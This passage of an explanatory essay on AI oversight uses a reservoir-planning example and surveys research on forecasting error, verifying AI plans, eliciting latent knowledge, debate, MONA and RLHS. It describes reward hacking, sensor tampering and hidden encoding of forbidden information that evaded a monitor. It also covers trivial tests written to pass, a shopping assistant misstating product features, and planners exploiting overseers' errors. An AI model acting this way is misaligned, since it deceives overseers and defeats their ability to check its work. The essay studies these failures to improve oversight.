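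The effect did not appear for influenza, or in artificial data in which growth was steady before a crash. Telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases reversed it, though naming the subject made no difference for extreme inflation. The most capable model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better. Still, all the models in a comparison had the same numbers, so the stronger models' extra error was reducible. An overseer can't assume that using a model with better general test results will bring the overseer's forecasts closer to $p^*$.

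The scoring method also mattered. Merrill and colleagues used a score that, in effect, applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results. When they scored the models at a single threshold, on worlds from a computer game, the more capable ones looked better again. A forecast can be right that cases will pass 1,000 and still be badly wrong about whether they will reach a million. The length of a shortage matters too, so a town that asks only whether it will run short could miss a similar error, such as a forecast of two days when the shortage will last two months.

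### Test the predictor in a simulated world

In real life the overseer never sees the true odds of a shortage, but in a simulation it can estimate them as closely as it likes. Suppose programmers build a simulated reservoir with soil, snow and weather. They save its complete state on 1 March and run it forward 10,000 times, with new random weather each time. If 500 runs end in a shortage, the chance of a shortage given that starting state is about 5%.

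They can also collect many saved worlds whose gauges show the same readings but whose soil differs. The share of these that end in a shortage is the best probability for someone who sees only the gauges. Let $P$ be the chance given the complete state, $G$ the chance given the gauges, and $q$ the forecast of a predictor that sees only the gauges. Its average Brier score over many worlds then splits into

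$$\mathbb{E}[P(1-P)] + \mathbb{E}[(P-G)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(G-q)^2].$$

The first term is the irreducible error, the second comes from missing measurements and the third from poor reasoning. For the overseer who said 20% for every reservoir, with the dry soil present but unmeasured, they are 0.0331, 0.0144 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.07. With real reservoirs, the overseer could find these amounts only by trying better predictors and better data, and could never be sure that it had found all of the reducible error. In the simulation, the programmers can calculate each part. (They must keep the computer's random number settings secret, because a predictor that knew them could work out the weather.)

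Martin and colleagues' artificial Twitter network works this way, since they reran each cascade 1,000 times. Merrill and colleagues used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer players run competing civilizations, for their main test. They stopped each game partway through, gave the models a written report on it, and asked about things like the size of a treasury many turns later. No model could have learned the answers from its training data, and the results didn't take years to arrive. The researchers could also change one feature at a time. In a simulated epidemic, the more capable models did worse, but they did better when steady growth replaced accelerating growth, so the acceleration was part of the cause.

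The town could test its predictor on a simulated reservoir and find that the predictor gives 20% when the right answer is 5%, or that it doesn't use the soil readings. But the test wouldn't show how much of the real risk is irreducible, because the programmers chose how random the simulated weather would be.

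## Separate what the planning AI knows from what nobody knows

An overseer may miss a failure because it lacks information the planner already has. Suppose the planner knows that lowering the reservoir will dry up the wells of a village downstream, but omits this from its proposal. The overseer could catch this failure by getting the planner to report what it knows. For a dry summer, the planner could report only the 5% probability that an ideal overseer already has. Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether people can oversee very capable AI, and most of their arguments concern cases like the wells.

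### Judging a plan that people could not have written

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who in 2022 published a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In points 28 to 30, which concern checking an AI's proposals, he argues that the AI considers options people don't, so they can't foresee all its choices or all the consequences. The results of its output also depend on a world that people only partly understand, so inspecting the output won't tell them whether those results will be good. A plan powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI would rely on discoveries people haven't made, so they couldn't work out all its effects from what they know. Yudkowsky adds that if people can fully understand an AI's plans in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they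 are in that field.

These points are mainly about the overseer's weakness. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky imagines showing thirteenth-century people a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. But the physics was the same then, and a modern engineer could predict the result from the drawing. Only point 29 could also cover unresolved facts, since a plan's results can depend on things like next summer's weather. Yudkowsky doesn't rely on that reading. He writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle", and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

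Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), disagrees about how weak the overseer is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that verifying something is much easier than generating it in virtually every field of practical research and development. A town engineer who couldn't invent a better pump can still tell whether one works.

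But the engineer usually finds out by switching the pump on. The overseer has to decide before anyone carries out the plan, so this experience applies well to the inflow calculation, which someone can redo in an afternoon, and poorly to anything people normally verify by trying it. Christiano himself lists harder cases. Some bad actions have no recognizable consequences for many years, and by then the world may be too complex for people to judge. An AI might also tamper with sensors in a way that people wouldn't recognize even after studying the proposal for a very long time.

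John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects to the general rule. He traces the intuition to a class of problems in computer science, called NP, which are defined by having solutions that are easy to check. Most practical problems aren't like that. Someone buying a fridge can't write down a test that a fridge passes only if it is the best one for them. Wentworth accepts that many properties of a plan are easy to check, but argues that one property people can't check is enough to cause disaster if their survival depends on it. This is a fair reply to the claim that verification is generally easy. But it doesn't show that any particular plan has such a property, and an overseer may be able to insist on plans without one.

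In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team also rated Yudkowsky's points. Point 28, on the AI's larger range of options, was among those they agreed with most. They disagreed about point 30, and one member rejected it for Christiano's reason. On point 29, one member agreed strongly, because in many important fields people usually can't observe the consequences easily or trace them to a cause. Another mostly agreed but suggested that overseers could judge the reasoning behind a plan instead of its consequences. That would work even for the dry summer, because an overseer can check how the planner arrived at 5% without knowing August's weather.

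### Would a supervising AI fall behind?

People can also use AI to help them check plans. But the planner might learn to plan years ahead while the supervising AI can still judge only the next day or week. In a 2022 debate with a more pessimistic researcher, Christiano asked how the planner would learn to do this, and why the supervisor wouldn't also learn it that way.

In the simple scheme, the planner and the supervisor are two parts of one AI model. Training rewards the planner for plans that people rate highly with the supervisor's help. It rewards the supervisor when people who have questioned it judge its answers about those plans to be accurate. Both parts see the same data, including the results of any experiments the planner runs. If the model learns how mountain snow turns into streamflow, the planner can use that knowledge to propose a water release, and the supervisor can use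 it to predict the result. Anyone who expects the supervisor to fall behind the planner therefore needs to name an ability that helps propose plans but not evaluate them.

This is a good answer to the claim that supervisors must fall behind, but sharing a model doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will use everything in it. Christiano says his research focuses on cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence and the supervisor answers without using that understanding. He also doesn't expect either to know the consequences perfectly. His goal is for the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs, and a supervisor that gave a 5% chance of a dry summer would meet that goal.

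Christiano conceded that an AI working with outside tools, even just pencil and paper, could in principle come up with a way to take power from people without representing that outcome anywhere inside itself. An overseer who inspected only the model would then miss the danger. But the AI's notes would still exist at the time of review, so the overseer could examine both together.

### Harm that the planner never thought about

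Wentworth has argued that overseers who look for harmful intentions may be looking for the wrong thing. People wiped out a Hawaiian plant called the chaff flower by building things near it, and he suspects that they hardly thought about the flower. A powerful AI could similarly destroy something people need as a side effect of a large project. Overseers who could read all of the AI's thoughts would find no plan to harm anyone, so they would have to predict the harm.

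Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, replied that before people carry out a proposal, they can ask the AI whether they will be happy with the outcome, and repeat the question every few minutes if necessary. He expects an AI to be able to answer such questions correctly before it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone by accident. A wrong answer would therefore probably be deliberate, and an overseer who could read the AI's thoughts could find evidence of that.

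Wentworth had two answers. First, nobody knows how to train an AI to take a question literally, look up the answer in its own model of the world, and put that answer into words. An AI might instead produce the kind of text that usually follows such a question, and people would mistake this for a considered answer. Second, people don't know what to ask. If they ask whether they will be happy, the question leaves out harms that they won't notice but would mind if they did.

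All of this also concerns the overseer's weakness. A botanist could have surveyed the building site and found the flower, so the harm was foreseeable even if the builders never thought about it. Shlegeris and Wentworth disagree only about whether questions would reveal it.

In the same discussion, the researcher Leo Gao separated three cases. In the first, the AI intends the harm, perhaps to prevent people from shutting it down. In the second, it foresees the harm as a side effect and doesn't care. In the third, it doesn't realize the harm will follow. Gao divided the third case into harm the AI could have foreseen but was too negligent to work out, and harm that would occur even if it tried its hardest to avoid it. He considered the last kind basically unavoidable and mostly outside the subject of alignment.

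Here is how the reservoir's possible failures compare:

| What goes wrong | What the planner knows | What anyone could know on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| The planner wants a shortage and designs the plan to cause one | That it will happen | That it will happen |
| The plan dries up the village's wells, and the planner doesn't care | That it will happen | That it will happen |
| The planner has the right inflow figures but adds them up carelessly | Nothing, though it could have | That it will happen |
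| A valve has a crack that nobody has inspected | Nothing | That it will happen |
| The summer is dry | The odds | The odds |

Gao's split depends on what a particular planner could have done, so it doesn't quite match the line between reducible and irreducible error. A planner that could have asked for an inspection of the valve but didn't was negligent. If the planner had no way to learn about the valve, it couldn't have avoided the failure, but someone inspecting the valve could still have prevented it. So an overseer can't conclude that nobody could have known about a failure just because the planner did its best.

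Gao also noticed that if an AI expects people to ask about the effects of its plans and to shut it down if they dislike the answer, it has a perverse incentive to prefer plans whose harms it can't see itself. By never calculating what happens to the wells, a planner could answer honestly without revealing any harm to them. But another AI, or a hydrologist, could still do the calculation.

### What it means for an AI to know

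Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan makes a similar distinction. Shah and colleagues call a failure misalignment if the AI knowingly causes harm its developers didn't intend, and a mistake if the AI doesn't know its output will cause the harm. By this definition, the power grid AI that burned out a transmission line made a mistake.

Shah and colleagues' fuller definition of knowing covers much more than what the AI can say. Harmful behavior counts as misalignment if it has an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, which means it must be present in the AI or its training. A factor that researchers can find by analyzing the AI's internal activity counts even if the AI can't put it into words. A bias that the AI absorbed in training counts too, much as a person can act on a prejudice without noticing it.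 An extrinsic reason is a fact about the surroundings that the AI didn't have. In their example, an AI tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who hasn't mentioned being at a funeral.

This makes negligence hard to classify. The careless inflow calculation looks like a mistake, since the planner didn't know the town would run short. But if training had made the planner careless by rewarding quick answers, the cause would be in the planner and its training, and the failure would arguably count as misalignment.

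Shah and colleagues apply the same distinction to oversight. They write that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI knew when it produced an output, and endorsed only the outputs they should. Their research on "amplified oversight" pursues this for one output at a time, aiming for feedback as good as that of a person who understood all the AI's reasons for the output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. An overseer who met this standard would find out about the wells, but might still approve the plan with the cracked valve, because the crack isn't among the planner's reasons. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing Wentworth, and give the example of an AI that designs a new compound without knowing that it has destructive properties.

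They leave mistakes out of their plan because they think severe harm is much more likely to come from misuse or misalignment, and that ordinary safety engineering can handle most mistakes. They name exceptions, including scientific research. If scientists had not already warned about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, an AI might have developed it without understanding the danger. Such a danger would follow from chemistry and biology that already exist, so better prediction could reveal it.

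In some cases it isn't clear whether the AI knows. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers an AI that predicts what sensors will show and chooses plans whose predicted readings look good. The reservoir's gauge might read "full" because the reservoir is full or because something has interfered with the gauge. If the AI has no practical way to distinguish these causes, even an honest AI couldn't report which one to expect.

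ARC compares this to a quick test for prime numbers. To check whether a number $n$ is prime, the test raises a smaller number $a$ to the power $n$ and divides the result by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always $a$. But a few numbers that aren't prime also pass for every choice of $a$. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who knew only this test, and searched for a prime with some other rare property, might keep finding numbers that pass but aren't prime. Mathematicians have since found tests that rule these numbers out.

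ARC's post says its author knows of no case where two clearly different causes lead to the same result and no efficient test can separate them. But the author sees only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "an efficient test always exists" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The post also warns against using a vague word like "knowledge" to decide which failures are somebody else's problem. The overseer could still detect these failures in principle. 561 has the same factors whether or not anyone can find them, and an ideal reasoner could likewise work out that the plan will disable a gauge.

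### Can a planner aim at a failure that nobody can foresee?

A hostile planner might try to use unresolved facts to hide sabotage. It could propose a plan that fails in a dry summer, so that everyone would blame the weather when the town ran short. But to be sure the plan would fail, the planner would need to know that a dry summer was coming. If it could tell this from what it knew on 1 March, that knowledge would be part of the information set, and $p^*$ would be much higher than 5%.

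The same holds over many plans. If a hostile planner chose 100 of the 1,000 reservoirs with a 5% risk each, hoping to cause shortages, it would cause about 5 shortages, the same as a planner that chose at random. It could do more damage by finding a plan with a 40% risk, but an ideal overseer would know about that risk too. So a planner limited to the information set can't aim at a failure that nobody can foresee.

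A real overseer is easier to fool. It may believe a plan has a 5% risk when the planner knows the risk is 40%, either because the planner reasons better or because only the planner has read a certain gauge. The overseer can therefore rely on the inference only to the extent that it has closed those gaps in reasoning and information.

It also doesn't mean the planner has to decide everything on 1 March, since a plan may act differently after some future event. For instance, the program that runs the dam's gates might follow one rule while the river is high and another once the river drops below a certain level. Nobody knows on 1 March whether the river will drop that far, but the rule for that case is already part of the program, so the overseer can ask what the program would do. In a large AI model, the rule may be spread across millions of numbers and very hard to find, but it is still a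 present fact about the plan.

A planner that keeps control of the gates after approval raises the same issue. By July it will know how dry the summer has been, and it could release water at the worst moment. The overseer can't predict a drought, but the planner's response to one would depend largely on goals and habits it already has in March. If the overseer can't find out what these are, it can approve the repairs without leaving the planner in charge of the gates.

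### What happens when the best-looking plan wins

A planner can take advantage of an overseer's errors without bad intentions, just by considering many plans and submitting the one that looks best to the overseer.

Suppose it considers 100. Let $V$ be a plan's true value, judged from everything anyone could know on 1 March, and let $E$ be the overseer's error about that plan. Assume that the two are independent and that both follow a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The overseer sees the score

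$$S = V + E,$$

and the planner submits the plan with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is about 2.51 on average, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because $V$ and $E$ vary equally, each contributes half of any given score on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[E \mid S] = \frac{S}{2}.$$

The winning plan's expected error is therefore about 1.77, whereas a plan picked at random has an expected error of 0. The winner's true value also averages 1.77, so it is a good plan, but it looks twice as good as it is. The error grows as the planner considers more plans, averaging about 1.09 for the best of 10 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's point 28, since a planner that searches more options will also find more that the overseer overrates.

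Let $U$ be the effect of the weather and whatever else remains unresolved on 1 March, with an average of 0 given everything anyone could know that day. The town ends up with $V + U$. The planner chose the plan using only the score, which contains no information about $U$, so the average of $U$ for the winning plan is still 0. This average stays the same whether the planner considered 10 plans or a million, so selection magnifies only reducible error.

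Selection can favor plans that are more exposed to the weather, such as those that keep less water in reserve, if the overseer's score ignores that risk. But the size of the reserve is a fact about the plan on 1 March, so overlooking it is part of $E$.

A better predictor is especially valuable here. Halving the overseer's typical error would cut the winner's average error from 1.77 to about 0.56 and raise its average true value from 1.77 to about 2.24. A perfect judge of $V$ would choose a plan worth 2.51 on average.

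An overseer that knows how large its errors usually are can also correct for them. In the first example, it should halve the winning score. This corrects its estimate of the plan's value, but the plan is still worth 1.77 instead of 2.51. The correction also assumes that the planner isn't choosing plans for their errors. A planner that knew the overseer's error on every plan could mislead the overseer most by submitting the plan with the largest error. That error would average 2.51 and the plan's true value would average 0, so halving the score would no longer be enough. But even this planner could not choose a plan by its $U$.

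### Can the overseer trust the predictor?

If most of the danger lies in the overseer's own errors, a trusted predictor would remove much of it, but the better-predictor view depends on being able to get one. AI systems may already know many things that an overseer would want to know, and getting them to report those things is called eliciting latent knowledge. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Neptune. Astronomers had to infer the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, but the facts about Neptune were already settled.

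*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes the standard worry, which involves two kinds of AI. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's own model of the world contains, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence the judge can see. Suppose the town trains an AI to answer questions about valves, and the town's engineers grade the answers using inspection photographs. If the photographs show every crack, both kinds of AI give the same answers and get the same grades. They differ only when the photographs miss a crack that the AI has inferred from, say, an odd drop in pressure. The direct translator then reports the crack, and the human simulator reports a sound valve.

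Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behavior is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The feedback can depend only on what the trainers observe. An honest AI and one that simulates the trainers' judgment can both receive perfect feedback, so the feedback gives no reason to prefer the honest one. The result covers systems that only make predictions as well as those that act, and Friedl and colleagues name Scientist AI, the predictor that Bengio's group proposes, as an example.

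The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce a simulator or rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that AI models can estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that track whether statements are true. One such method looks for an internal signal that is consistent between a statement and its negation. But Shah and colleagues report later work showing that arbitrary signals can pass this consistency test equally well, and that in practice the method picked up the most prominent feature in the data.

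*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides models for testing such methods. Researchers trained these models to know and use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they know it. A second AI then tries to work out the secret. The test is useful because the researchers know the secret and can check the second AI's answer. Knowledge that an AI acquired on its own, in a form that people don't understand, may be harder to extract.

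Bengio and colleagues instead try to build a predictor that is honest from the start, by separating claims from facts and never rewarding it for the effects of its forecasts. They argue that to let a harmful plan past the overseer, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They also argue that few of the predictors that training could produce would do this, and that nothing in the training would favor them. Under assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are, they prove that the chance of ending up with one is small.

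This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which rules out only a guarantee that holds with certainty. The result instead gives a small probability of error under stated assumptions, and Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers. The important disagreement is over whether a misleading predictor would be a rare accident, and Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt it. An AI that understands the world already has a model of how people think, and training could easily repurpose that model to predict what a person would say. Simulating a human judge in this way would be a convenient shortcut that could produce matching errors across thousands of questions. Bengio and colleagues rely on their unfinished sorting software to remove this shortcut.

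Someone could also misuse an honest predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for Scientist AI, warns that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the results of each action. The proposal calls for technical, security and legal measures to prevent this.

The better-predictor view assumes that a large part of alignment has already been solved. A predictor has to give accurate and honest answers but doesn't need good goals, so it may be easier to build than a planner that needs no overseer. But getting honest answers about things that people can't check is one of the central unsolved problems in alignment. Someone who says that a strong enough predictor would have caught a failure is assuming that this problem has been solved, as well as that forecasting has improved.

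The problem is milder for forecasts whose outcomes people can eventually observe correctly. If a predictor gives a 5% chance of a shortage in August, the town will find out in August whether it ran short. Over many such forecasts, the trainers can compare the predictions with what happened instead of with what they believed, and a system that merely repeated their opinions would do worse wherever those opinions were wrong. This comparison wouldn't help with a gauge that reads "full" when the reservoir is empty, or with Christiano's harms that nobody can recognize for many years. In those cases the overseer would have no results to compare with the forecasts, and it would have to base its trust on what it knew about the predictor's training and internal workings.

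## Match the oversight method to the cause of the failure

Researchers have proposed several ways for an overseer to check an AI's work, including its forecasts, or to train the AI so that its work needs less checking. Each method suits some causes of failure better than others. The town can't use any of them to find out on 1 March whether August will be dry, but several can improve its estimate of the odds.

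### Let two AIs argue

In a debate, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and they narrow their disagreement until the judge can check what is left. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 and proved that it could let a judge with little computing power settle problems far too large to check directly. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a long change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns a wrong value. After a few exchanges, the argument depends on which version of a software library the program uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

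A debate could expose the planner's inflow error in the same way. Suppose the planner says streams will bring 40 million cubic meters of water by August, and a critic says the total is wrong. The planner breaks the total down by month, the critic disputes the figure for May, and the planner breaks that figure down by stream. Eventually they disagree only about a single addition, which a town engineer can redo by hand.

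The critic can also ask how the planner knows that the valves are sound. If the planner has no inspection report, the judge learns that nobody has inspected them and can send someone to do it. The debate itself won't reveal the crack, because neither AI has evidence of it.

If the judge asks whether August will be dry, the two AIs can argue without reaching anything the judge can check, and a judge who insists on a yes or no will reward whichever AI is more persuasive. Asking for the probability works better because the judge can check the evidence for it. The critic might say that the planner ignored the dry soil, and the planner might cite a century of rainfall records. After reviewing this evidence, the AIs can agree on 5%, but further debate won't settle whether August will be dry.

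Debate can also fail when the facts are already settled. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim that each range contains no factor. The honest AI can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, so one of the 1,000 claims must be false. But it can't identify which one, because finding the factors could take longer than the age of the universe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and report that it arose in earlier experiments on debate.

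Their solution, prover-estimator debate, lets the honest AI answer with probabilities:

1. The prover claims an answer, and the estimator states the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones that would together establish it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. The prover gains points if they bear out its bet and loses points if they contradict it.
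4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the two repeat the process. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false and give each a 1-in-1,000 chance of being false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't profitably bet against any of these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, hold off a dishonest prover with only somewhat more computing than the prover.

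An honest prover can win too, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only a small doubt about the whole. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority survives even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. But a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold has a 63% chance of containing a mistake if each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The protocol rejects some true claims because nobody can find a stable argument for them. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error. The proofs are about idealized debaters, and AI models trained this way might behave differently.

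The proofs cover yes-or-no questions whose correct answer can be supported by a checkable argument. On 1 March, no such argument exists for what August's weather will be. In the protocol, the estimator's probabilities represent uncertainty about facts it has not been able to compute, such as the factors of a number, so the protocol mainly addresses reducible error.

The betting rule still shows what a correct probability of an unresolved fact would look like. Suppose the town settled the bets in August, and the estimator had said 3% when the best available probability was 5%. A prover who bet that 3% was too low would gain 0.97 points if the town ran short and lose 0.03 if it didn't, for an average gain of

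$$0.05 \times 0.97 - 0.95 \times 0.03 = 0.02.$$

If the estimator had said 5%, neither bet would gain points on average. A probability is therefore accurate when no debater with the same information can expect to gain by betting against it. But the judge has to award the points in March.

An earlier kind of debate handles chance directly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version in which one AI states a probability for each step of a random process and the other can challenge any of them. The judge settles a challenge by drawing many independent samples of that step and counting the outcomes. Even if an error in one step changes the final probability by no more than the size of that error, the formula gives roughly 20 million samples or more. The town has perhaps a century of records and can't rerun the spring, so the judge would have to sample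 from a computer simulation and accept its errors.

Holland and colleagues also show that debaters have a lot of freedom even when the verdict is correct. A debater can alter many of its numbers slightly without losing, and the amount of information it conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. It can also choose which facts to mention. A planner that honestly reports a 5% risk might still win the council over by spending most of the debate on how badly the dam needs repair.

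### Reward sound steps instead of good results

Other methods change how the planner learns. One is to grade each step of its reasoning instead of the final result. A grader could mark the inflow sum wrong, object that the plan assumes without evidence that the valve is sound, and accept the 5% estimate for a dry summer.

This makes the planner's reward depend less on luck. If the town rewarded the planner whenever August went well, a planner that ignored drought would be rewarded in 19 years out of 20. Chandak and colleagues describe a similar problem in training AI forecasters on yes-or-no questions, where bad reasoning often leads to the right answer and earns the same reward as good reasoning. But a grader can only correct steps it recognizes as wrong, and the crack in the valve doesn't show in the planner's reasoning.

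MONA, the training method in which an overseer rates each action by how useful it looks for the future, goes further by removing later rewards from the calculation. An ordinary system learns to choose the action that leads to the largest total of present and future rewards,

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA, it learns to maximize only

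$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval of that one action.

MONA is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps. For example, a planner might ask to recalibrate the reservoir's gauge in March so it can release too much water in June without the reading falling. In ordinary training, the reward for a good June reading also reinforces the March request. MONA rewards the request only with the approval the overseer gives it at the time, and an overseer who sees no need for recalibration has no reason to approve.

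Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three tests. In one, a language model reviewed made-up loan applications. It rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Another model penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

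With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then used the tone to decide. The monitoring model detected almost none of this. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

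In another experiment, a model wrote test cases for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write trivial tests that a bad program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower score in training but wrote better programs, judged by tests it hadn't seen. The remaining experiment used a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect its reward twice. The ordinary agent learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't.

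The cheating returned when approval depended on results. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the copy's score to approve or reject the rewritten text. The model soon learned to pass the nationality to the copy through the tone of its writing.

A stronger predictor may not improve MONA if it predicts the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each action will turn out. In the loan test, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the action without knowing why the traders liked it. The forecast would be accurate about the score, but the score isn't what the overseer needs to know. An overseer should ask a predictor whether the town will have water, not whether the gauge will read "full" or the planner will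 get a good grade.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as a proposal that misstates the inflow. An overseer who knows the risk of a dry summer can reward plans that keep more water in reserve, but the training gives neither the overseer nor the planner new information about the weather.

### Judge a plan after a simulated outcome

Unlike Farquhar and colleagues, who keep outcomes out of the overseer's judgment, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) include simulated outcomes in *RLHS*. They worry that people who rate an AI's advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and that the AI can win a high rating by making them too optimistic.

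In Liang and colleagues' method, a user gets advice from the AI and acts on it. A simulator then generates what happens next, and a human or AI rater sees this before giving the grade that the AI trains on. They tried the method on a shopping assistant, using another AI model as both the simulator and the simulated customer, and compared the result with an assistant trained on ratings given before the outcome.

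They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. The shoppers rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
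|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement. For a product that does meet it, the benefit is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price the shopper paid. Shoppers liked the two assistants about equally at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings often led them to buy the wrong thing. In one of the paper's examples, such an assistant claims that two televisions have 8K resolution when neither does.

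The differences are large, and the experiment is good evidence that hindsight discourages an AI from hiding bad news. But the assistant could see every product's features throughout. A television's resolution is a settled fact, and the assistant could see it just as the planner knows that the village wells will run dry. The experiment didn't test whether the method helps with outcomes that nobody can look up.

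In those cases, the grade is only as accurate as the simulator. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can be inaccurate, but argue that its errors don't depend on what the AI tells the user, so the AI has no reason to distort its advice. This is a fair answer to the worry about persuasion, because a planner's advice can't change how much rain the simulator produces. But the simulated rainfall may still be unrealistic. If the programmers assume that the valve is sound, it will hold in every simulated summer. If the simulator gives droughts a 1% probability when the best estimate is 5%, running more simulations will only bring the observed rate closer to 1%.

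Training can also make the simulator's errors matter more. If the simulator underestimates how much water evaporates from a shallow side basin, plans that store water there will get good grades, and the planner will learn to propose them. The same selection effect makes the best-looking of 100 plans look better than it is.

The number of simulations shown to the grader matters too. If a plan has a 5% risk of a shortage, a grader who sees one simulated summer will see a full reservoir 19 times out of 20. Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that a good result will raise the grade more than it should. Showing 1,000 summers, about 50 of them with a shortage, would give the grader the simulator's odds instead of one random result.

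Farquhar and colleagues consider foresight safer than hindsight for AI systems much more capable than people. Their loan test supports this view, since the hidden signals returned when approval was based on playing the task out. But Liang and colleagues found that people give high ratings to advice that misleads them, and foresight doesn't solve that problem. Farquhar and colleagues would leave it to other oversight methods, such as debate.

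An overseer reviewing a single plan can avoid part of this dispute. It can simulate the reservoir plan to help it decide on 1 March, without training the planner on the result. The simulator's errors would still affect the decision, but the planner wouldn't have learned to exploit them.

### Train the predictor on what really happened

Real outcomes don't have a simulator's errors, but they arrive late. AI developers can avoid the wait by using events that happened after a model's training data ends. These events are in the future for that model, even if they happened last year.

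Chandak and colleagues trained their forecaster on such events, using questions like who would become Ukraine's prime minister. For each question, the model gave an answer and the probability $q$ that the answer was right. It scored $1-(1-q)^2$ if it was right and $-q^2$ if it was wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average score is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]-(1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq-q^2,$$

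which is highest when $q=p$. The model therefore does best by giving the likeliest answer and an honest probability.

Training on this score alone made the model explore less on hard questions, probably because the formula gives so little reward for a good guess on them. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, its highest possible average score is 0.0025, barely above the 0 it gets for any answer with a stated probability of 0%. Rewarding correctness alone made the stated probabilities less accurate, so Chandak and colleagues combined the two rewards. They also had to remove hints about the answers from the questions, because a model trained with the hints left in became worse at forecasting.

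The town could train a predictor on old records from many reservoirs, giving it only what people knew on 1 March of each year and scoring it on what happened by August. It could learn how often summers like this one turn dry. It might also learn that one in fifty uninspected valves of a certain age leaks. That rate would be a good reason to inspect the valves, but it wouldn't show whether this particular valve leaks.

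Scoring predictions against outcomes works worst for the most severe failures, because they are rare. If each plan of a certain kind has a 1-in-10,000 chance of making a dam collapse, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 such plans will cause no collapse. A predictor that rated the risk as zero would then have a perfect score.

### Look for forecasts that contradict each other

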